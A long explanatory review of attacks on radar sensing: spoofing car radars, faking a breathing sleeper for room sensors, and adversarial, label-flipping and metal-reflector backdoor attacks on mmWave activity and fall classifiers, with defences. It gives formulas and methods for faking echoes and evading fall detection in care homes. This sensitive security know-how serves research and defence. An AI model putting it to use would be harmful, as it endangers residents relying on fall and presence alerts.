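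Interference from another radar rarely sustains such a ghost by chance. Suppose two radars both repeatedly sweep 500 MHz in 100 microseconds. A true echo from within 10 m returns in less than 67 billionths of a second, so a stray chirp can pass for an object in the room only if it arrives within a window of that length, about one part in 1,500 of the chirp. If the radars' clocks differ by ten parts in a million, their timing drifts apart by 10 microseconds every second, and the stray chirp crosses the whole window in about 7 milliseconds. The ghost appears too briefly to trigger an alert that requires detections over 20 seconds. To keep a false person in place for minutes, a transmitter has to follow the timing of the radar it deceives.

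## From fake vehicles to fake people, 2012 to 2023

Most methods for deceiving a room sensor began as attacks on cars. Until the early 2020s, nearly all published attacks on FMCW radar concerned vehicles, where a false echo can cause a crash because cruise control and emergency braking act on what the radar detects. Researchers learned to fake distance first and then speed. Faking a breathing chest takes the same control over an echo's phase as faking speed, but on a much finer scale.

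### False distance, then false speed

*Physical-Layer Attacks on Chirp-based Ranging Systems* (Ranganathan, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the earliest attacks on chirps, which targeted pairs of radio devices rather than radar. One device sends a message, the other replies, and the round-trip time gives the distance between them. Companies sold such systems for monitoring children and for safety in mines. Each bit of the message is a chirp, with rising frequency for a one and falling frequency for a zero.

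An attacker relaying the reply can make it seem to arrive early by starting to send each chirp before receiving all of it. Ranganathan and colleagues could tell from about a fifth of a chirp whether its frequency was rising or falling. Their attacker transmits a meaningless signal until then and switches to the correct chirp, which the receiver accepts as a complete one that arrived early. Every microsecond gained takes 150 m off the measured distance. From simulations and experiments with a commercial system, they concluded that an attacker could shorten the measured distance by 150 to 600 m, depending on the length of the chirps. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker changes the message's arrival time without changing its contents.

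*MadRadar* (2023), a later attack on vehicle radars, notes that this trick doesn't work against FMCW radar. Such a radar exchanges no messages with the objects around it. It compares each echo with the chirp it is transmitting at that moment, so a false echo has to match that chirp.

*A Platform for False Data Injection in Frequency Modulated Continuous Wave Radar*, a master's thesis by Chauhan (2014), describes an attack meant to make a vehicle look closer than it is. The false echo has to reach the radar before the real one would, so the attacker must start transmitting before the radar's own chirp arrives. Chauhan's attacker continuously transmitted a set of chirps with staggered start times. When the radar's chirp arrived, the attacker dropped every chirp except the one whose timing matched the desired distance. The set was certain to contain a match only if it covered every possible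 start time. The thesis tested the idea with radios joined by cables of 31 m and 121 m, and assumed that the attacker's vehicle would absorb or deflect the genuine signal.

Researchers then attacked real cars. In 2016 Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu presented attacks on the radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras of a Tesla Model S. Their research group's project page, USSLab's *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, reports that jamming and spoofing left the car blind or malfunctioning. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) considered earlier published radar attacks too simple to be dangerous, because they ran through cables or sent noise that a radar could easily detect. Knowing the radar's waveform in advance, they sent false chirps through the air from roadside transmitters to a Lincoln MKZ test car. Its radar detected obstacles that did not exist and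 put real ones in the wrong place. Their five scenarios included needless hard braking and a forced lane change.

A convincing vehicle also needs a speed that fits its changing distance. FMCW radar measures speed separately, from the change in phase between chirps. If a ghost car comes closer with every reading while its measured speed stays at zero, even simple software can reject it. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, therefore controlled both quantities from a single transmitter. It listened to the first two chirps in each group, worked out when the others would come, and answered those with chirps of its own. The delay of the false chirps set the ghost's distance. To give the ghost a speed v, the transmitter advanced the phase from each chirp to the next by

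Δφ = 4πvT/λ

where T is here the time between chirps. In that time a real object would move a distance vT, so this is the formula for a moving chest, 4πΔd/λ, with the same small movement repeated at every chirp.

Komissarov and Wool faked a car's emergency stop 15 times. The fake car appeared to brake at 10 m/s² from 60 m ahead and reach the radar about three and a half seconds later, with its distance and speed consistent throughout. The attacker and the victim were laboratory radios connected by 15 m cables, and they operated at 1 GHz instead of the 76 to 81 GHz that car radars use.

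### Why a separate chirp needs nanosecond timing

An attacker who generates a separate chirp has to match the radar's timing very closely. Radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, and the radar halves that distance to account for the round trip, so an error of one nanosecond misplaces the ghost by 15 cm. An error of ten nanoseconds, or 1.5 m, could move a fake sleeper off the bed. *mmSpoof*, a 2023 paper by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, puts the required precision for 24 GHz car radars at less than a nanosecond and presents an attack that avoids the problem.

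The attacker also has to keep the timing right, because clock drift displaces a deliberate ghost just as it does one caused by a neighbouring radar. A mismatch of one part in a million makes the ghost move away at 150 m/s. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, developed methods for estimating a radar's sweep, timing and frequency from its transmissions and then tracking the clock errors. They call this difficult at millimetre wavelengths, especially with off-the-shelf equipment, and tested their methods only in simulation.

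Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, had difficulty synchronising an attack on real 77 GHz hardware. They used two radars of the same model, one as victim and one as attacker, but the internal clocks ran at slightly different rates. Even with a synchronisation cable between the radars, they could not align every chirp perfectly. Timing an attack is harder still because a typical radar is silent most of the time. In one configuration they describe, the radar transmits and listens for only 1.3 per cent of each cycle, and a false chirp that arrives at any other time has no effect.

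Ordean and Garcia then removed the cable. The attacker knew the shape of the radar's chirps but not their timing, and sent its own chirps at a rate chosen to overlap often with the radar's listening periods. The radar detected several false objects approaching at about 1.6 cm/s. This slow drift implies that the two series of chirps kept pace to about one part in ten billion, much closer than two ordinary clocks normally would. Ordean and Garcia suspect that drift between the clocks brought the chirps into line over time. An outsider with different equipment could hardly rely on this happening. In a bedroom, such a false object would also drift the width of a single bed in about a minute, without the back-and-forth movement of breathing. The same work describes a different kind of attack, which uses noise to hide real objects from a radar.

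Imitating a chest with separately generated chirps would be harder still. The radar tracks the phase of an echo against its own wave, so any mismatch between the two transmitters' frequencies shows up as movement. At 60 GHz, a difference of 1 Hz shifts the phase by one full cycle every second, which looks like steady movement at 2.5 mm/s, nearly the top speed of a sleeper's chest. That difference is less than two parts in a hundred billion, so an uncorrected clock error would hide the breathing the attacker wanted to show.

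### Returning the radar's own signal

All these problems come from using a second transmitter with its own clock. An attacker can avoid them by receiving the radar's chirp, altering it slightly and sending it back. The returned chirp has the right slope because the radar made it. Its timing and phase follow the radar's clock, and the false echo stops whenever the radar pauses.

A useful alteration is a small shift in frequency, because the radar calculates distance from the beat frequency. A device that shifts the returning chirp by an amount F changes the apparent distance by

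ΔR = cF/(2S)

where S is the chirp's slope, as before. With the earlier example of a chirp that sweeps 500 MHz in 100 microseconds, 100 kHz corresponds to 3 m. Suppose the device is 3 m from the radar. If it lowers the frequency of the returning chirp by 50 kHz, the gap between the two chirps widens and the radar reports an object at 4.5 m. If it raises the frequency by 50 kHz, the radar reports one at 1.5 m. A device that merely delayed the signal could only make itself look further away.

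Lazaro, Porcel and colleagues (2022), in *Spoofing Attacks on FMCW Radars with Low-Cost Backscatter Tags*, produced such a shift simply, with a tag that returns a radio signal while switching it rapidly on and off, much as tags in shops and warehouses do to send their identity to a reader. Switching the signal at a steady rate creates copies above and below its original frequency. On the radar, one copy appears as an object farther away than the tag and the other as an object nearer by the same amount. At low switching rates, the two false objects differ in speed instead. The tag also amplified the signal, making the false echo nearly as strong as one from a small vehicle. Lazaro and colleagues needed no copy of the chirp and demonstrated the effect on a 24 GHz radar. The method's weakness is that the false objects come in pairs. Nallabolu and colleagues remark of an earlier tag that mirrored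 targets on either side of the device are easy to recognise.

The device in *mmSpoof* shifts the frequency of the whole signal in one direction, so only one ghost appears. But the shift also changes the phase from one chirp to the next, which the radar measures as speed. A ghost moved 10 m further away might therefore have a random speed that reveals it as fake. Vennam and colleagues solved this by choosing shifts that turn the phase through a whole number of cycles between chirps, so the radar measures no phase change and no speed. The attacker uses one of these shifts to set the distance and adds a much smaller one to set the speed. The attacker can only set the distance in steps, but for a typical radar these were about 30 cm, roughly the width of a range bin.

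Vennam and colleagues tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24 GHz radar at distances of up to 100 m. The device estimated the chirp's starting frequency, slope and timing from the radar's transmissions, so the attacker didn't have to know them beforehand. It also returned a stronger signal for nearby ghosts than for distant ones, as real objects do. In trials with the radar on a moving car, the median success rate was 98.23 per cent for distance and 97.34 per cent for speed. Success rate here means how close the radar's readings came to the intended values, not how often the attack worked. An error of 1.8 per cent on a false distance of 30 m is about half a metre, which hardly matters on a road but could determine whether a fake person appears to be in bed or beside it.

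The device can't change the direction from which its signal comes, so a ghost car in the next lane stays there. Indoors, a fake person would always appear on the line from the sensor through the device. An attacker faking a sleeper for a wall-mounted radar that measures direction would need a position in line with the radar and the bed, perhaps in the room behind the bed. For a ceiling radar above the bed, that line runs down through the mattress.

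### A stationary ghost in a room that contains a wardrobe

A car has to respond to stationary obstacles. Vennam and colleagues give the example of a parked car that is blocked on its other sides and could fail to pull out because its radar detects a ghost vehicle in front. Nallabolu and Li's earlier paper, *A Frequency-Domain Spoofing Attack on FMCW Radars and Its Mitigation Technique*, also used a frequency shift to place a false object at any chosen distance, but the object could only be stationary.

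That ghost would have very little effect in a bedroom, because presence software would filter it out along with the furniture. To get past the filter, its echo would need the small, slow phase changes that a breathing chest produces. Nallabolu and colleagues start from this requirement in their 2023 work, which they believe was the first to assess such attacks on FMCW radars used to detect people.

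Two of its three authors had already imitated breathing for Doppler radar, the simpler kind. In *Spoofing Attacks to Radar Motion Sensors with Portable RF Devices*, Rodriguez, Wang and Li (2021) considered systems that continuously check a user's identity by heartbeat and breathing patterns. They first switched the phase of a radar's returned signal between two values, which added artificial frequencies to the radar's reading. They then varied the phase smoothly in the pattern of a moving chest, and the reading showed the signs typical of a heart and lungs, both as a curve over time and as peaks in the frequency spectrum. Because a Doppler radar doesn't measure distance, they didn't have to simulate a particular distance to the chest.

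Nallabolu and colleagues note that this method suits only small movements. A breathing chest shifts the phase of a 5.8 GHz signal by a fraction of a cycle. Someone who walks one metre shifts it by nearly 39 cycles, and their arms and legs add faster and slower components.

### A copied walk

To fake walking, Nallabolu and colleagues first recorded the movement of a volunteer walking away from a 5.8 GHz Doppler radar. Then, with nobody walking, a device 2.5 m from the radar received its constant tone, shifted the tone's frequency from moment to moment to match the recording, and sent it back. The radar compared the returned tone with its own, as usual, and recovered the recorded movement.

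The resulting micro-Doppler signature closely resembled the original, including the varying speeds of the limbs. When the researchers swapped the recording's two channels, which together encode direction, the fake person appeared to walk towards the radar instead. The attacker must know the radar's operating frequency, because the same walking speed produces a different frequency shift at 5.8 GHz than at 24 GHz. The researchers calculated a maximum distance of 15 m with their equipment.

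They compared the two signatures by eye and didn't test the copy on a trained classifier. A classifier might detect differences that a person would miss, although a copy of a genuine signature should be harder to reject than an invented one. In principle the same method could replay any recorded movement, including a staged fall, but the published test covers only walking.

Nallabolu and colleagues also propose legitimate uses for the equipment, such as testing radars and producing training examples for activity-recognition software without recruiting many volunteers. Such examples would be valuable for fall detection, where real recordings are scarce.

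### A synthetic chest

A fake person must have both a distance and a moving chest to fool an FMCW radar. The simplest version of the device imitated only the chest movement. It received each chirp, shifted its phase slightly and sent it back, and the size of the shift rose and fell in a slow rhythm. The radar calculated the distance from the chirp's travel time, as usual, and detected a changing phase in the range bin for that distance.

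The breathing movement corresponded to a phase change of 50 degrees. The radar's chirps were centred on 5.9 GHz, where the wavelength is 50.8 mm. Rearranging the earlier formula Δφ = 4πΔd/λ gives

Δd = λΔφ/4π = 50.8 mm × 0.873/12.57 ≈ 3.5 mm

where 0.873 is 50 degrees in radians. This lies between the chest movements that Sacco and colleagues cite for a person facing the radar and for one with their back to it. The heartbeat signal was a twelfth as strong, which comes to about 0.3 mm if the device responded in proportion, and that too is a realistic value.

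With the device 1.5 m away, the radar detected a target at 2.4 m. The extra 0.9 m arose because the signal took about six nanoseconds to pass through the device. This offset stayed roughly the same when the researchers moved the device, so an attacker could measure it once and allow for it. Over 20 seconds, the phase in the target's range bin varied at 0.25 Hz and 1.2 Hz, so software would report 15 breaths and 72 heartbeats a minute. The researchers switched on the radar and the device at different times to confirm that the attack needed no synchronisation.

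A second version combined this artificial chest with the frequency shift, which let the researchers move the fake person without moving the device.

| Experiment | Distance from radar to device | Distance of fake person |
|---|---|---|
| Chest movement only | 1.5 m | 2.4 m |
| Chest movement only, through a 25 cm wall | 2.25 m | 3.27 m |
| With frequency shift, outwards | 1.5 m | 4.9 m |
| With frequency shift, inwards | 1.5 m | 1.65 m |

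The fake person appeared at 1.65 m, still slightly beyond the device. Without the shift, it would have appeared a metre farther away, because this version added a delay equivalent to 1.15 m. This version also returned a weaker signal and a noisier imitation of breathing. The shift caused the unwanted phase rotation that Vennam and colleagues describe. In two separate tests, the shift alone created apparent vibrations at 50 Hz and 4 Hz. A car radar might tolerate an error of that size, but human breathing is well below 1 Hz, so the attacker can use only shifts that cause almost no rotation, and this limits the choice of distances.

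The wall experiment is relevant to care homes, where an attacker might have access to the next room but not to the resident's. The radar stood half a metre from the wall and the fake person appeared 3.27 m away, well beyond the wall's far side, so a sensor programmed with the size of its room could discard that target. To make the fake person appear inside the room, the attacker would need the version with the frequency shift, which Nallabolu and colleagues consider unsuitable through walls because it requires a stronger incoming signal. The result is more serious for the security radars they had in mind, which look for people on the far side of a wall.

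### Passing two tests for a human being

Nallabolu and colleagues then processed the recordings with two methods that researchers use to separate people from furniture. The first was a filter that removes anything still or very slow, much like subtracting a running average. It suppressed the surrounding reflections and left the fake person as the strongest target. This was expected, because the filter is meant to detect slow movement, which the device produced.

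The other method was harder to fool. It measures how much the signal strength in each range bin varies over time. A human body reflects unevenly and spans a range of distances, so even small chest movements change the strength of its echo. The device returned its signal from a fixed antenna at a constant strength, so the signal varied much less than a real person's echo. When the researchers also varied the strength of the returned signal, it passed, and the breathing and heart rates remained readable.

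The change left a small extra peak in the spectrum at 20 Hz, where no human vital sign lies. Nallabolu and colleagues acknowledge that they reproduced only enough of a human echo's variation to deceive software that measures total variation. A detector that examined the pattern of the variation might have rejected the fake. In the second success, the attacker was also adapting to a known test and could inspect the result and try again. Someone attacking an unfamiliar product would not know which test it applied.

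### From a 5.8 GHz bench to a bedroom at 60 GHz

The prototypes were benchtop equipment built for frequencies around 5.8 GHz, whereas most new room sensors work near 60 GHz. The wavelength at 60 GHz is only a tenth as long, so a phase change of 50 degrees would represent just 0.35 mm of movement. Imitating the same 3.5 mm chest movement would take about 500 degrees, which is well over a full cycle, and the device would have to move from the end of one cycle to the start of the next without a visible jump. The signal also weakens more as it travels through the air. Nallabolu and colleagues thought a 24 GHz version was feasible with ordinary components but noted that inexpensive 60 GHz parts were still scarce. *mmSpoof* later showed that an attacker could shift and return the signal of a commercial 24 GHz radar, but it did not test imitating a chest.

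The radar they attacked was also their own laboratory design. They recorded its output and analysed it afterwards with software they controlled. They did not test a commercial care product or the kind of alert rule used to decide whether to call a nurse. Twenty seconds of convincing breathing could briefly fool some presence detectors, but to hide an empty bed for an hour, the device would have to keep up the deception while staff walked past and doors opened. A sleeper's breathing also changes in depth and rate over an hour, while the fake breathing kept a perfectly even rhythm.

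To imitate breathing at a fixed distance, the attacker needs only the radar's approximate operating frequency, which a scanner could find. Moving the fake person requires the chirp's parameters and the distance to the radar, and the researchers assumed the attacker had both. A radar that keeps changing its chirp slope would defeat the moving version. The researchers did not measure direction, so their experiments do not show whether a sensor with several antennas would place the fake person in the bed.

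In FMCW mode, all the fake people stayed still. To fake a walking person, the device would have to spread the torso and limbs across several range bins and move the whole pattern from bin to bin at a speed that matches the phase. Nallabolu and colleagues left this for future work, along with the search for features that distinguish an electronic target from a real one. At night, though, a stationary fake matters most, because a resident who has left the bed should trigger an alert and a false sleeper could prevent it. This could work even if the radar still picked up the resident's own echo, provided that the software took the breathing in the bed as proof that nobody had left it.

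## Attacks on the software that recognises falls and activities, 2021 to 2026

A false radar echo can fool software that has no flaw, because the data it receives is false. Other attacks slightly alter a genuine recording to exploit weaknesses in the trained model that labels it. These attacks matter most for fall detection, which usually depends on such a model, whereas software can estimate a breathing rate with filters alone.

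### How a small change turns a fall into "sitting down"

A classifier gives each possible label a probability and reports the most probable one. Developers train it by reducing the loss L, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. They calculate how L responds to each of the model's internal weights and adjust the weights accordingly. An attacker can run the same calculation on the input instead, keeping the weights fixed, and change the input so that L rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

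x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, such as a micro-Doppler image, and x' is the adversarial example. For each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives whether L rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε.

Suppose a toy classifier reads an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. A positive total means "fall" and a negative one means "sitting down". A real fall produces a total of 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 82 per cent. The attacker sets ε to 0.01, or 1 per cent of the brightness range, and changes every pixel by that amount, darkening those with positive weights and brightening the others. Each change lowers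 the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2. The total is now −0.5, the probability of a fall is 38 per cent, and the classifier reports "sitting down".

Random noise of the same strength would typically move the total by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the deliberate changes, because its contributions would mostly cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with a noisy receiver and still fail when someone chooses the changes. Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but their output often responds to very small changes in the input much as a weighted sum would.

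To calculate the gradient in the formula, the attacker needs the model's weights or a similar model to use in its place. The attacker also needs x, the image of this particular fall, and a way to replace it with x' before the classifier reads it. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) identifies three points in a smart home where the replacement could happen: when the radar generates its frames, when the frames travel to a computer in the house, and just before they enter the classifier.

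An attacker who can already rewrite the data has simpler options, such as substituting an old recording of the resident sitting down. An adversarial example is harder to spot afterwards because the stored image still looks like the fall that took place. But the access it requires would itself be a serious security failure in a care home.

### Full and partial knowledge of the model

Ozbulak and colleagues used 2,347 recordings of nine people making six hand gestures, including drumming, swiping left and giving a thumbs up, in front of a low-power FMCW radar. The recordings did not include falls. The researchers trained three neural networks of different designs, the smallest with about 650,000 adjustable weights and the largest with nearly 18 million. The networks recognised the gesture in 67 to 74 per cent of unaltered recordings of people who were not in the training data.

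The attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. One method repeated the gradient step many times, changing each pixel by less than one grey level in 255 each time. The other, the Carlini-Wagner method, searches for the smallest change that makes the network score the chosen label clearly above all others. The table gives success rates for the two networks without a memory component.

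| What the attacker has | Repeated gradient step | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 100% | 97–99% |
| Its design, and recordings of other people | 35–79% | 31–54% |
| Its training recordings, but not its design | 28–35% | 27–30% |
| Only a similar model and similar recordings | 19–30% | 18–21% |

The more sophisticated method did worse because the researchers limited computing time, as they would expect in a real attack. The third network, which has a memory component for following a gesture over time, was no harder to attack overall. Attack examples prepared on the other two networks succeeded against it in 19 to 38 per cent of cases.

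The attacker in the bottom row is the closest to an outsider, but still has useful knowledge. Such an attacker could perhaps buy the same model of sensor and record with it. A success rate of about 20 per cent is poor for hiding one particular fall, because the attacker has only one chance. It is more useful for causing false alarms, because the attacker can try again whenever the resident moves. If each attempt had an independent 18 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would cause at least one false alarm 86 per cent of the time.

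Ozbulak and colleagues also changed the classification without altering any frame that showed the gesture. Their networks expected clips of 50 frames, so the software padded shorter clips with copies of a typical frame. Changing only this padding produced the attacker's chosen label in 74 to 84 per cent of cases when the attacker had full knowledge, and in 25 to 68 per cent when the attacker had less. In most limited-knowledge settings this worked better than changing the gesture itself, although it needed larger changes. The attacker can also prepare the padding once and reuse it. A fall detector that pads short clips in the same way could have the same weakness, but one that classifies a continuous moving window has no padding to alter.

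The Carlini-Wagner method altered some gesture frames much more than others. To find out why, the researchers replaced one frame at a time with the typical frame and measured how far the score for the correct gesture changed. The frames that affected the score most were also the ones the attack had altered most. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for highlighting the parts of an input that influence a network's output, identified largely the same frames. In a fall, the most influential frames would probably include those showing the short burst of high speed. Developers could use Grad-CAM to check whether their detector depends on only a few frames, which would make it easier to mislead.

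All these changes were digital. Ozbulak and colleagues did not try to produce them with radio waves, and they did not test a defence. They suggested that reflective objects in the room, or on a person's body, might have a similar effect.

### One pattern for every movement

A fall is over within a second or two, so an attacker has little time to calculate a change for that particular recording. The attacker can instead use a universal perturbation, a single pattern prepared in advance that causes errors when added to many different recordings.

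In 2023 Yucheng Xie and colleagues presented a single attack pattern for millimetre-wave radar at INFOCOM, a computer networking conference. It made the classifier report a label the attacker chose across different activities. They attacked two kinds of model, one that takes heatmaps of the echoes as input and one that takes a grid of small cubes showing which parts of the space contain reflections. In the black-box version, they trained a substitute model to imitate the target's answers and used a generative network to compensate for a shortage of recordings. The average success rate was above 90 per cent. Both target models were for fitness tracking, so the experiments covered exercises, not falls.

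Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, describe Xie's attack as digital and consider producing such signals over the air an unsolved problem. In the toy example, the attacker has to darken about half the pixels. A transmitter can easily brighten part of a radar image by adding an echo, but to darken it, the transmitter has to send a signal that arrives out of step with the true echo and partly cancels it. At 60 GHz, the same signal brightens the pixel instead if the body is more than about 0.6 mm from where the attacker predicted, a distance that a falling body covers in less than a millisecond.

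Research on Wi-Fi sensing, which recognises activities from the way people disturb ordinary network signals, suggests that physical limits could make a universal attack pattern much less effective. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested patterns with a tenth of the power of the original signal. Without constraints, the patterns succeeded 59 per cent of the time on one set of activity recordings and 72 per cent on another. When the researchers allowed only realistic changes, the rates fell to 30 and 21 per cent. The results also varied widely between models.

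*Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing* describes a physical attack that misled Wi-Fi activity recognition about 90 per cent of the time in tests with 35 participants over three months. The attacker slightly altered the reference symbols that a transmitter includes in its packets and a receiver uses to measure the signal path. The result doesn't carry over directly to radar, because a Wi-Fi receiver measures a signal from another device, which the attacker may control. A radar generates its own signal and compares the echo with it.

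An attacker who controls the transmitter may not need the classifier's gradients. In *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025) simulated a Wi-Fi transmitter that shifted the frequency and phase of its signal from one frame to the next. The shifts smeared the micro-Doppler signatures of simulated pedestrians and cyclists and, in the worst case, cut a classifier's accuracy from 88.5 per cent to below 10 per cent. This is closer to jamming than to an adversarial example, because the altered image looks plainly different. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) describes another physical approach, which imitates whole events with a metasurface, a panel that changes how it reflects radio waves.

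### Wrong labels in the training data

An attacker who corrupts the training data doesn't need access to the sensor. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, lists dependence on data among the features that make these systems vulnerable. Because recordings of people are scarce, developers may combine their own with public collections, contributions from users and work by contractors. Any of these sources could supply false labels. A reviewer may miss them because radar heatmaps of a push and a pull, unlike photographs of a cat and a dog, are hard to tell apart by eye.

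Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, tested how altered labels affect a classifier. They used 10,650 radar recordings of 25 volunteers, who made six hand gestures in six rooms. The gestures formed three pairs with similar paths: push and pull, slide left and slide right, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns. One attack replaced labels at random, another swapped labels between gestures with different paths, and the third swapped them within a pair. All three attacks left the recordings unchanged.

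The researchers trained two versions of the classifier. The first was trained conventionally on the labels and reached 96.4 per cent accuracy on clean data. The second used contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent recordings with the same label as similar and recordings with different labels as dissimilar. This version reached 97.9 per cent on clean data but was more vulnerable to false labels, because each false label creates many misleading comparisons. With 20 per cent of labels changed at random, both versions fell to around 70 per cent.

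A developer with a trustworthy test set would probably notice such a large drop, but an attack on falls alone could be much harder to notice. *PECL* (2025), a study of activity recognition, describes a public radar dataset from the University of Glasgow with recordings of 20 volunteers, some made in residential care facilities. Only 198 of the 1,622 recordings show falls. Relabelling a fifth of the falls as "sitting down" would change 40 labels, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Overall accuracy might hardly change even if the detector missed many more falls, so a developer needs to check accuracy for each class separately.

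To repair the damage, Singha and colleagues trained the network without using the labels, so that it learned which recordings resembled each other. They then compared each recording with its 250 nearest neighbours and took the most common label among them as a suggested correction. The network trained mainly on recordings whose original labels agreed with those of their neighbours, and on pairs of recordings that were likely to be alike. The method doesn't require a set of labels that the developer already trusts. With 40 per cent of labels changed, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for all three attacks. On clean data, it rose slightly, to 98.8 per cent.

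The repaired classifier also stayed above 90 per cent when the attacker changed 80 per cent of the labels at random. If the false labels are spread evenly over the five wrong gestures, each accounts for 16 per cent of a typical neighbourhood, so the correct label, with 20 per cent, is still the most common. An attacker who always changes "push" to "pull" doesn't split the false labels, and Singha and colleagues found that such consistent changes damaged the repaired classifier more than random ones.

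Labels on falls would be harder to repair because there are few recordings of falls. In the Glasgow collection, a fall has at most 197 other falls among its 250 neighbours, so at least 53 must show something else. If many of the fall labels are also false, "sitting down" could become the most common label among the neighbours. A developer could use fewer neighbours, but each false label would then have more influence.

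### A backdoor that responds to metal

Bi and colleagues developed a backdoor attack, a kind of poisoning that is harder to discover. A model with a backdoor classifies ordinary inputs almost normally but gives the attacker's chosen label when a particular trigger is present. Their trigger was a small, flat piece of metal worn on the body. The attacker adds some recordings with the metal's reflection and the wrong label to the training data, and the model learns to associate the reflection with that label. Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to wear the metal and needs no transmitter or access to the computer.

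The researchers looked for the frames and the position on the body where the reflector would have the most effect. They trained a substitute model and ranked the 32 frames in a gesture using SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's answer. They then simulated radar echoes to find where on the body a reflector would most change the model's internal features without greatly altering the heatmap. The attacker must know the target model's general design, which Bi and colleagues consider realistic because developers often use similar published designs.

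The researchers tested the attack with a real millimetre-wave radar. Three people supplied the training recordings in a corridor, making the same six hand gestures as in the label-flipping study. The attack took place in a classroom, so the reflector had to work in a place that was not in the training recordings. In the main comparison, each poisoned recording had eight altered frames.

| Test | Attack success |
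|---|---|
| Selected frames and body position | 84% |
| Less suitable position, such as the leg | 66% |
| First eight frames instead of the selected ones | 57% |
| Neither selected frames nor selected position | 48% |
| Selected frames and position, metal under clothing | 82% |

The clothing result matters because a carer might notice a metal plate on a resident's chest but miss one inside a cardigan. The attack worked less often when the false gesture had a very different path from the real one. The software misread a push as a right swipe in more than 60 per cent of cases and as an anticlockwise turn in more than 70 per cent.

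The attack was easier to notice during training. Poisoning lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary recordings from 99.4 per cent to about 90 to 95 per cent, although a developer who had never trained a clean version for comparison might accept the lower figure. The results in the table also required a poisoned-sample injection rate of 0.4, whereas the attacker that Bi and colleagues describe supplies only a small part of the training data. Even if the rate applies only to the gesture under attack, the attacker would have to provide a large share of the examples of that gesture.

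In these experiments, the attacker wears the metal reflector to make the system misclassify their own movement, as an intruder might do to avoid detection. In a care home, the victim is the person who falls, so somebody else would have to hide the reflector in the resident's clothes or on something they carry. Bi and colleagues suggest that the trigger could also sit elsewhere in the room, but they tested it only on the body. Walking frames, wheelchairs and belt buckles also reflect radar strongly, so they might trigger a backdoor in a fall detector by accident. The published tests don't measure how often this would happen.

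Bi and colleagues proposed two defences but did not test either. A separate model could detect the reflector's signature in both training recordings and live data. Developers could also add correctly labelled recordings of people wearing such reflectors, so that the recognition model learns to ignore the metal.

### The missing test on falls

Researchers have not published an attack on a deployed radar fall detector. The radar experiments by Ozbulak, Xie, Singha and Bi used gestures or exercises. A fall differs from both because the whole body moves, usually within a second or two, and the person often stays on the floor. An attacker who made the classifier label a fall as "sitting down" might still have to defeat a second detector that looks for someone lying there. A single false "fall" might also not trigger an alert if the system waits to check whether the person gets up. An attack's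 success rate against a classifier is therefore an upper limit on its success rate against a system that also checks what happens next, unless the attack defeats that check too.

A digital test on falls would be fairly easy, because the Glasgow collection already contains labelled falls and the attack methods are public. It could report separately how often an attack hides a fall and how often it makes a harmless movement look like one. The average success rate over six hand gestures can't provide either number, because it weights every mistake equally.

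A physical test would need more care, because volunteers would have to fall onto mats while researchers produced the interference, and the test would have to include a commercial product's complete alert process. High accuracy on recordings that researchers made themselves is weak evidence here. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked how activity-recognition models cope with unexpected conditions, even without an attacker.

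### Breathing pauses and adversarial training

The nearest test on a clinical task was on detecting sleep apnoea, using Wi-Fi instead of radar. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for WiFi-based Apnea Detection System*, a 2023 conference poster by Ambalkar, Zhao and colleagues, describes a network trained to detect pauses in breathing from changes in the signal between a router and a small computer. The software first checked that the person was lying or sitting still, then filtered the signal to obtain the breathing pattern. The network was 85 per cent accurate on unaltered recordings.

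The researchers then altered the recordings digitally, with full knowledge of the model. At the same permitted size of change, the one-step gradient method reduced accuracy to about 40 per cent, a repeated version to 29 per cent, and a third method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, to 25 per cent. The altered breathing curves still looked much like the originals, so a clinician who reviewed them might recognise a pause that the software had missed.

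Ambalkar and colleagues report overall accuracy, which combines missed breathing pauses with false detections. The difference matters to patients because a missed pause could delay treatment, while a false detection might lead to an unnecessary examination. The attack also assumed access to both the model and the data. It shows that a breathing classifier can be as fragile as a gesture classifier, but does not show whether someone could cause the same errors by radio in a bedroom.

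They also tried adversarial training, the most common defence against adversarial examples. The developer creates such examples during training, labels them correctly and trains the model on them along with the ordinary data. Against the strongest attack, this raised accuracy from 25 to 51 per cent, still far below the original 85 per cent. If the network had only two labels to choose from, "pause" and "normal", 51 per cent would be about the same as random guessing.

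Adversarial training has also made radar classifiers more robust. Czerkawski (2022), in *Robustness of deep neural networks for micro Doppler radar classification*, found that two networks were extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples and made mistakes when a recording started slightly earlier or later. Training on adversarial examples and time-shifted recordings reduced both problems. The time shifts matter in ordinary use because a fall can begin at any point in the radar's recording window.

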